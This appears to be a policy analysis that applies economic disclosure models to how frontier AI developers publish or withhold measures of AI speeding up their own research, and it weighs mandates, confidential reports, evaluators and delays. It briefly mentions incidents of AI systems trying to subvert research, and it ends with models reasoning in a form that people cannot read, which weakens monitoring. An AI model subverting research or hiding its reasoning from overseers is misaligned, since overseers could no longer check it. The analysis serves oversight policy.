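The timing of the loss curves fits the first prediction well. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. OpenAI had the same kind of data in those years, but Cornelißen describes the publication of such data as new in November 2026, about nine months after the steep fall began. Anthropic's loss stayed at 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models in 2024 and 2025, and the company also published only after a large improvement. Both companies included the flat years when they published, but by then those years made the recent fall look steeper.

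The safety account also explains the timing. Cornelißen notes that the question of what to measure had been open since September, when Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down together. Before then, a loss curve would have had no obvious use in policy.

Other disclosures are harder to reconcile with a threshold. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, covers both where its agents help and where they perform unevenly. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents working on their own completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. Anthropic's August statement that AI had not yet doubled its research speed was not especially favorable either.

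A defender of the threshold account could reply that the "news" is the whole report. If a report is strong overall, a few failures in it may do little harm and make the successes more believable. A second reply could draw on a model by Beyer and Dye, which Bird describes, in which some managers are honest and publish everything, while others publish some bad news to pass for honest. A developer that expects to ask for investors' trust repeatedly would have reason to publish some bad news too. But neither reply follows from Verrecchia's model, where nobody pays to publish news below the threshold.

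The other half of the prediction, that middling news stays private, is nearly impossible to test because outsiders don't see what developers withhold. One withheld figure did come out, Anthropic's August estimate of a speedup just below 2. That was strong news by the standards of outside forecasters, so its absence from the public report counts slightly against the prediction.

### Share sales and facts that rivals already know

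Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, put the value of publicly traded Anthropic at about $1.2 trillion in late November and that of privately held OpenAI at $1.25 trillion. News that raised either valuation by 1% would be worth about $12 billion, so both companies had reason to publish good news.

Anthropic published a good deal in the months before late November, but so did OpenAI, which had no shares on the market. OpenAI may have been thinking of its next funding round or of an offering of its own. A share sale also has legal effects that make the test harder to interpret. The law requires much of the filing's content, so the filing can't count as voluntary disclosure, and American rules limit what else a company may say to promote itself while the sale is pending. A company's lawyers could therefore want it to say as little as possible just when it cares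 most about its valuation.

The evidence for the third prediction is better. Much of what the two loss curves contain is old, and a rival can do little with the loss of a 2023 model. Anthropic's internal models were no longer much of a secret either. A week before Kaplan's reply, Parekh wrote about insiders at both companies who feared what their unreleased models could do. Developers also publish compute totals, which outsiders can estimate, more freely than compute shares. The most recent part of OpenAI's curve is an exception. It gave competitors a clearer picture, which it could not have done if they had already known it.

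### How outsiders read silence

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI are the other three large developers. Google DeepMind has published at least one detailed account of AI speeding up its own work, reporting in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent, had made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Meta's finance chief told investors in January 2026 that output per engineer had grown 30% since the start of 2025, mostly because of coding agents. Meta's figure covers engineers across the company, and none of these figures is an aggregate multiplier for AI research. It is unclear whether SpaceXAI has published anything comparable.

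Google had not joined the exchange of loss curves by early December. Mowshowitz had called on all frontier developers, including Google, to publish theirs, and 机器之心 reports that people repeated the call to Google after Anthropic replied. Asking for the data is different from concluding that it must be bad. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside estimate, allows that Google DeepMind's speedup could be substantially larger if most of its staff are using Anthropic's models as part of a compute deal, and it bases this on the staff's tools rather than on Google's silence.

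The model may explain why silence matters little in these cases. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so news about the speed of their AI research changes their valuations proportionally less than it would change Anthropic's or OpenAI's. When *σ* is small relative to *c*, almost everyone stays silent whether the news is good or bad, so investors learn little from the silence.

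Anthropic said nothing about its loss for twelve days after OpenAI published. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, thanked OpenAI and added, "More than Anthropic did!" Mowshowitz wrote that if Anthropic thought loss was a poor metric, it should explain why. Both remarks were about Anthropic's openness, and neither suggests that its pretraining was weak. Earlier that month, forecasters had responded to METR's heavily redacted assessment by expecting faster progress.

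This prediction has the least support of the four, at least among people who write about AI in public. Investors might be more suspicious. Now that Anthropic's shares trade, a researcher could look at how their price moves when a rival publishes a measure that Anthropic hasn't, but would need many such episodes to separate the effect from everything else that moves the price.

### Once a developer has started

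The basic model covers a single disclosure decision, whereas developers decide again every few months. Bird studies a firm that decides twice, with new profits to report each time and an unchanging disclosure cost that only the firm knows. Investors therefore use the first decision to estimate that cost, which affects how they interpret the second.

In the earlier example, publishing costs half of developers 15 and the other half 30. Low-cost developers publish news worth more than 38.7, high-cost developers publish news worth more than 53.7, and investors value a silent developer at 23.7. If a developer publishes news worth 45, investors can work out that its cost is 15, because a high-cost developer would have stayed silent. If it is silent the next time, they value it at only 15, because they know that a high cost can't be the reason.

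News worth 80 would not have had this effect, since both kinds of developer publish it. Only middling news reveals a low cost. Being known for a low cost has some value, because investors deduct less for what past disclosures have done to the firm, and Bird finds that firms may publish poor results for this reason. That offers another possible explanation for cautious reports from AI developers. (The example keeps the original thresholds. In Bird's full model firms look ahead, so the thresholds move as well.)

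Bird finds that repetition generally makes low-cost firms publish more and high-cost firms publish less. If costs vary widely but are low on average, and firms discount the future more heavily than investors do, every firm publishes everything. In an earlier model by Einhorn and Ziv, from 2008, investors know the cost but aren't sure how often the firm has information. Publishing once still leads investors to expect more, but it brings no reward for having a low cost, so repetition makes firms publish less.

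OpenAI has already created expectations of this kind. Its September and November reports both covered agent use, code and experiments, so readers would notice if a third report left one out. In September the company also said it had met its goal of an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If that month passes without an announcement, people will assume the project is late.

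Anthropic went further in September by planning to let outside evaluators from several organisations monitor its metrics. A company that expected publishing to become very costly would be reluctant to agree to this, so the plan is some evidence that proprietary costs are low. A promise of regular reports would also be evidence of this, and the harder the promise was to break, the stronger the evidence would be.

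Bird assumes that costs stay the same, but they may not. If AI agents do most of a developer's research by 2028, records of their work will be worth more to rivals than they are now. If a developer then stopped reporting for that reason, investors would think it had bad news, because its 2026 reports had persuaded them that its cost was low. A developer that foresees this might avoid starting a series, or might publish a different metric each time so that no series visibly stops.

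### Other explanations for silence

Developers might also stay silent because outsiders doubt that they have measured their speedup, because nobody could verify the figure, or because they fear regulation.

Investors' doubt about whether a developer has measured its speedup can't explain a redaction, but it could explain why developers that have redacted nothing stay silent. The model in Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, suggests a test for these developers. As investors' private information becomes more precise, a firm that is silent because of costs becomes less likely to publish, since investors are less wary of its silence. A firm that benefits from doubt can become more likely to publish, since investors can better tell that it is hiding something. So if developers disclosed more after investors' private research improved, that would favour doubt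 over cost as the explanation for their silence.

If developers withhold figures because outsiders can't verify them, a credible audit should lead them to disclose those figures. METR's assessment was close to such an audit, yet Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence. Proprietary costs explain those redactions better than weak verification does. But Anthropic let METR publish the headline figures, so weak verification may well have been the obstacle to disclosing those.

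Under the threshold account, a developer that fears regulation should hide numbers close to a legal threshold, whether or not rivals could use them. Anthropic recently did the opposite. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, revealed alongside Kaplan's post that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. Laws in California and New York impose safety duties on frontier models above that threshold. Anthropic has argued since June for lowering it to 10^25, and used the disclosure to support its case.

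The disclosure doesn't fit a strict version of the proprietary cost account either, because newcomers learn from it that a frontier model needs less computing power than most people thought. Anthropic may have judged that newcomers without its methods could do little with that information. A lower computing threshold for regulation would also bring more of Anthropic's smaller competitors under the same rules.

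## Mandates, confidential reporting and outside evaluators

California and New York make frontier AI developers publish safety frameworks that also cover models used only inside the company. According to a 2026 report by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, neither law requires any disclosure specific to automated AI research. Legislators who want more have several options, which change different parts of the disclosure model. A mandate takes away the choice to stay silent. Confidential reports, industry totals and delayed publication reduce *c*, the cost of disclosure. An outside evaluator can publish a conclusion while keeping the evidence from rivals.

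### What a mandate costs

If every developer has to publish, each loses *c*. The table compares this with voluntary disclosure when values are spread evenly from 0 to 100.

| Cost of publishing (*c*) | Average cost if voluntary | Average cost if compulsory | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 15 | 10.5 | 15 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 12 | 30 | 18 |

Developers that would have published anyway lose nothing extra under a mandate, so the whole increase falls on those that would have stayed silent. It grows with the square of *c*, because a higher cost means both more silent developers and a bigger loss for each. Doubling *c* from 15 to 30, for example, quadruples the increase. A mandate therefore costs developers little if it covers information that rivals can barely use, but a great deal if it covers methods.

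As with voluntary disclosure, developers as a group gain nothing from the extra cost. Any gain has to come from how governments, the public or rivals use the information. When *c* is 15, a mandate requires disclosure from the 30% of developers that would have stayed silent, so it is justified only if each new disclosure is worth at least 15, on average, to everyone else.

Those 30% have the weakest news, which may not help a regulator much. A mandate is more informative in Wagenhofer's model, where rivals react only to strong developers, so the strongest may stay silent. The mandate would reveal those developers, but it would also provoke rivals to act against them.

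A law can't compel a developer to publish a figure that nobody has produced. Toner and colleagues note that companies often have little incentive to spend much on collecting such data. A mandate that covered only existing figures would give them a reason not to produce any more. Chan and colleagues add that companies could understate how far they have automated research for fear of government intervention, and could define categories of work differently, which would make comparisons misleading.

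### Why a developer might ask for a mandate

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal legislation, would require companies to publish reports on how they track progress towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up the development of AI. In September, OpenAI repeated that it and other companies should have to track this progress publicly. Its main reason was that people need to understand how AI drives research inside the labs to have a say in how AI is developed. Another reason, given in the blueprint, is that without shared measurements, developers may race harder and find it more difficult to tell when to add safeguards.

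A developer that already publishes has little to lose from such a law. In the threshold model, its own cost stays the same and it can read what its rivals had withheld. In the loss-curve example, where publishing cost 6 and reading a rival's curve was worth 4, a law covering both developers would leave each with a net cost of 2. If the law also covered a third developer whose curve was worth as much to read, each would have a net gain of 2.

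OpenAI's support is therefore weak evidence about how much its speedup information is worth to rivals. The blueprint would also let companies redact trade secrets and proprietary information, which removes most of the competitive harm from reporting their most valuable material. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the blueprint's obligations form a sequence with unstated prerequisites. For instance, comparable reports need a common measure, and OpenAI wrote that policymakers lack reliable ways to measure progress towards self-improvement.

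### Would compulsory figures displace voluntary ones?

Legislators would probably start with numbers that are easy to collect, and developers might then volunteer less detail. In the earlier bell-curve example, halving how much news could move valuations raised the share of developers that stayed silent from about 13% to about 68%. A compulsory headline figure that halved investors' uncertainty would have the same effect on disclosure of a detailed breakdown, because the breakdown would add less information.

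Banerjee and colleagues found that public information can also lead firms to volunteer more, contrary to what they call common intuition. In the copying example based on Dye (1986), a requirement could either encourage or discourage further disclosure, depending on how close it brought rivals to copying.

A mandate may also displace private conversations. Toner and colleagues report that some participants in the Georgetown workshop who had government experience praised companies' willingness to share information informally. Strict legal requirements could give company lawyers more say over what officials hear, and could write into law a list of indicators that soon goes out of date. Toner and colleagues suggest using softer methods where possible, such as informal requests and invited testimony. These methods work best with companies that are already cooperative.

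The Institute for Progress wants developers to publish much more about automated research, but opposes a law requiring it. It would reserve mandates for risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the documents that set out how models should behave. For other disclosures, it hopes to revive an earlier norm of openness by having employees and industry bodies press companies to be as open as OpenAI was in 2020, when it published GPT-3's architecture and training recipe in detail.

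The institute considers the commercial risks "manageable" for two reasons. The first is that most frontier developers in the United States and China probably already understand the industry's general technical metrics, so publishing them would change little. This is an argument that *c* is low. The second is that the public interest in what individual companies are doing outweighs commercial sensitivity. That may be true, but the benefit goes to other people and gives a company no reason to volunteer the information, so the second reason supports a mandate better than it supports a norm.

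The items on the institute's list also differ in how much their publication would help a rival. Researchers' impressions of AI tools would help very little. A breakdown of how much progress came from pretraining, reinforcement learning, data and algorithms would show a rival where to look for better methods. The institute makes an exception for breakthroughs that foreign companies lack, but those are also likely to be what a developer most wants to hide from its American competitors.

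### Rules against half-truths

American securities law already forbids half-truths, which are true statements that mislead because of what the company left out. *On the Disclosure of Half-Truths and the Duty to Update* (Beyer and Dye, 2023) finds that managers in its model disclose a wider range of information under such a ban, even though a manager who can't publish only the good part could choose to publish nothing. Investors in the model also become more skeptical of silence.

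The manager in the model may hold two pieces of news and wants investors to value the firm as highly as possible. If the law allows half-truths, the manager can hide bad news by publishing nothing or by publishing only the good piece. A ban on half-truths removes the second option. Kinni (2023), in *When It Comes to Half-Truths, No News Is Bad News*, explains that a ban also makes disclosures more credible, so managers find it worthwhile to publish news that is less favorable than what they would have published before.

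Suppose developers that report a certain speedup are worth 60, except for the half that know their speedup came mostly from extra chips, which are worth 40. If those developers can publish the speedup and hide the role of the chips, investors value everyone who publishes it at 50. If hiding the role of the chips is banned, investors can infer that a developer publishing only the speedup has nothing to hide, so they value it at 60. The other developers must either publish both facts and be valued at 40, or stay silent. If investors value silent developers at 30, these developers publish both facts.

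The managers in this model care only about what investors think, and adding proprietary costs can reverse the result. In the earlier example, publishing a headline cost 5, publishing it with its evidence cost 15, and 90% of developers published the headline. If the law treated a headline without its evidence as a half-truth, only the 70% of developers worth more than 30 would publish anything. Rivals would learn much more, and investors would learn less about the weakest developers. A sensible rule would therefore let developers withhold evidence that supports a headline but make them disclose facts that would change how people read it, such as a large increase in research compute.

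Beyer and Dye also studied a duty to update, which makes managers correct an earlier statement when new information contradicts it. In their model, the duty doesn't reduce what managers disclose at first, and it increases what they disclose later. It would suit speedup figures, which can go out of date within months. A developer that had announced a speedup of "less than two" would have to say so when its estimate passed two. But according to Kinni, some courts don't recognise the duty, and a vague original statement doesn't trigger it. A company that had said only that AI made its research "significantly faster" wouldn't have to update the statement. Beyer is reluctant to base policy recommendations on the model, partly because real investors may not be fully rational.

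### Telling only the government

Confidential reporting reduces *c* because rivals see the information only if it leaks. Suppose publishing a breakdown would cost 30, and a confidential report has a 10% chance of leaking. In the even spread, 40% of developers publish the breakdown anyway, so a leak can't hurt them. The other 60% each face an expected loss of 3. The average cost across all developers rises from 12 to 13.8, compared with 30 under a public mandate.

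Investors don't see a confidential report, so it doesn't raise a developer's valuation. A developer that cared only about its valuation would never volunteer one, even if the risk of a leak were tiny. The developers whose informal sharing officials praised at the Georgetown workshop must have had some other motive, such as goodwill with regulators or concern about safety. If a government can't rely on those motives, it has to make confidential reports compulsory.

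Chan and colleagues recommend that governments build confidential reporting systems and suggest starting with four metrics: how companies allocate computing power, computing's share of research spending, AI's role in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI systems try to subvert research. Incident reports are sensitive because they could damage confidence in a company's products and show attackers where its defences are weak.

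Toner and colleagues describe a two-tier system in which the government receives the details and the public gets more general reports. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, takes this approach to safety. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), developers could remove trade secrets from their public reports, while large developers would also have to tell the Commerce Department about catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. The US House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) is more relevant to speedups. As quoted by the Institute for Progress, it would require developers to report an internal model that, "when unprompted", has shown it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. Reporting that a model has crossed this threshold would reveal less than reporting a speedup multiplier, but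 officials would also learn less.

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious proposals, including a revised FRONTIER Act, that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports on a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that directly addresses AI's role in developing new models.

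### Industry totals and delay

A government that holds confidential figures could publish an average for the whole industry. Chan and colleagues point out that this makes compute efficiency less sensitive, because a lagging company no longer has to reveal where it stands. But there are only about five large developers, and each can subtract its own figure to work out the average for the others. If the five used an average of 20% of their research compute for AI agents, a developer that used 10% would know that the other four averaged 22.5%.

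Voluntary disclosure makes this worse. If three of the five have already published shares of 10%, 25% and 30%, the remaining two must add up to 35%. If one of them uses 15%, it can work out that the other uses exactly 20%. Rounding the average helps a good deal. If the government rounds it to the nearest five percentage points, the total for the five could be off by up to 12.5 points either way, so the other developer's share could be between 7.5% and 32.5%.

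An industry average can also hide a large speedup at a single developer, which is what matters most to a regulator. The average is 1.6 whether five developers all have a speedup of 1.6 or four have 1.2 and one has 3.2. In the second case, that one developer may be pulling far ahead of the others and of any public oversight. Industry averages are therefore better suited to spending and efficiency than to speedups.

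Delaying publication reduces *c* because rivals may find the information themselves first. In the earlier example of a method that rivals would get within about seven months on average, *c* was about 14 for immediate publication. It would be about 5 under a rule that required publication after six months, and about 2 under one that allowed a year.

Delaying publication would also give the public outdated figures. With a six-month delay, people would have read in August that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research and development work, when the share had already reached about 26%. Chan and colleagues warn that many of their metrics already lag behind events, so governments may have little time to act once a worrying trend appears. A delay makes more sense for methods, since researchers can still learn from a year-old training technique. A government could receive figures in confidence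 immediately and publish them later.

### Who checks the evaluator?

An outside evaluator can make a headline claim believable without giving rivals the evidence, as METR did for Anthropic. But if the developer can redact whatever it likes, the public gets a conclusion it can't check. If the developer can also block publication, it will release only conclusions favorable enough to clear its disclosure threshold, as it would without an evaluator. To prevent this, the developer has to agree to publication before anyone knows the result, or the law has to require publication.

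Several proposals would give people outside the companies access to the full evidence. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates frontier models, would certify independent assessors. They would regularly check developers' measurements of progress towards self-improvement and report to CAISI. Under the FRONTIER Act, as PolicyRisk summarises it, licensed verifiers would see unredacted material from the largest developers at least every six months. The White House has already told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues.

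These arrangements let officials check the evaluator, but most people would still have to trust both. Two evaluators working separately from the same evidence would give the public better grounds for trust, because readers could compare their conclusions. If each had a 10% chance of leaking evidence worth 30, the expected cost would rise from 3 to 5.7, still far below the cost of publication. Security standards could reduce it. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, gives this as one reason OpenAI prefers federal rules for assessors to separate state rules.

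Evaluators who have to explain in advance why each item of information bears on a particular risk can check for known dangers but have little chance of noticing a new one. An evaluator who works inside the company and can ask open questions will find more, but will also see more of the developer's methods, so a leak would harm the developer more.

### Publishing nearly everything

"Total research transparency", part of a plan for the United States and China to regulate AI development together, would remove most of these compromises. It would make the algorithms, code and documentation of every frontier project public almost immediately. Model weights, much of the training data and a few other sensitive items would stay secret. Outside scientists could then examine the evidence themselves, and everyone could see whether companies were following the agreed rules.

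In the threshold model, the loss of secrets is a drawback of disclosure. Proponents of this plan partly intend that loss, because a developer that can't keep a better algorithm to itself has less reason to race to find one. Losing secrets would also weaken the incentive to find useful algorithms, and the leading developer would lose the most.

The proponents acknowledge several drawbacks. Secret projects outside the agreement could use the published algorithms. Companies might avoid safety research that could make them look bad, since they could not hide the results. Leading developers and much of the American government would probably oppose the plan.

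The proponents very roughly estimate that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under total transparency. If researchers worked at secure sites that released only redacted reports and finished models, they expect that 47% would still leak, mainly because researchers come and go. Locking the researchers in would reduce the figure to about 14%. If these guesses are right, only 20 percentage points more would leak under full publication than under redaction. But the estimates cover leaks to secret projects over an unspecified period, and a commercial rival gains much more from getting a method today than from piecing it together from former employees a year later.

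### Matching the information to the channel

The table shows one way to divide speedup information among these channels, based on how useful it would be to rivals and how quickly the public needs it.

| Information | Suitable channel | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate multiplier | Compulsory publication, with a common definition | Rivals learn little, and an industry average could hide a leader |
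| Evidence behind the multiplier | Outside evaluators, with an unredacted copy for the government | Someone has to check it, but rivals could infer methods from it |
| Gains by research stage | Confidential report now, publication later | The details point to methods, but rivals catch up |
| Compute shares | Frequent confidential reports, with broad categories made public | Changes can reveal a training run |
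| Techniques | No routine reporting, and voluntary publication once rivals have them | The cost is high, and officials seldom need the recipe |

Choosing how to disclose figures is hardest for compute shares. Dean and Larsen's format is meant for checking a promise to slow down, and a long delay would make the shares useless for that. If governments or auditors do the checking, they can receive the shares confidentially and announce only whether each developer has kept its promise. If developers want to reassure one another without relying on a government, they may have to publish the shares and accept the competitive harm.

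Officials can usually judge how fast research is going without knowing how a developer trains its models. But developers should also have to tell the government about any method that is dangerous in itself, even if it is their most valuable secret. For example, a developer might speed up its research by letting models reason in a form that people can't read. The multiplier would look like good news to investors, and officials who saw only that number would not know that the developer had become less able to monitor its models.
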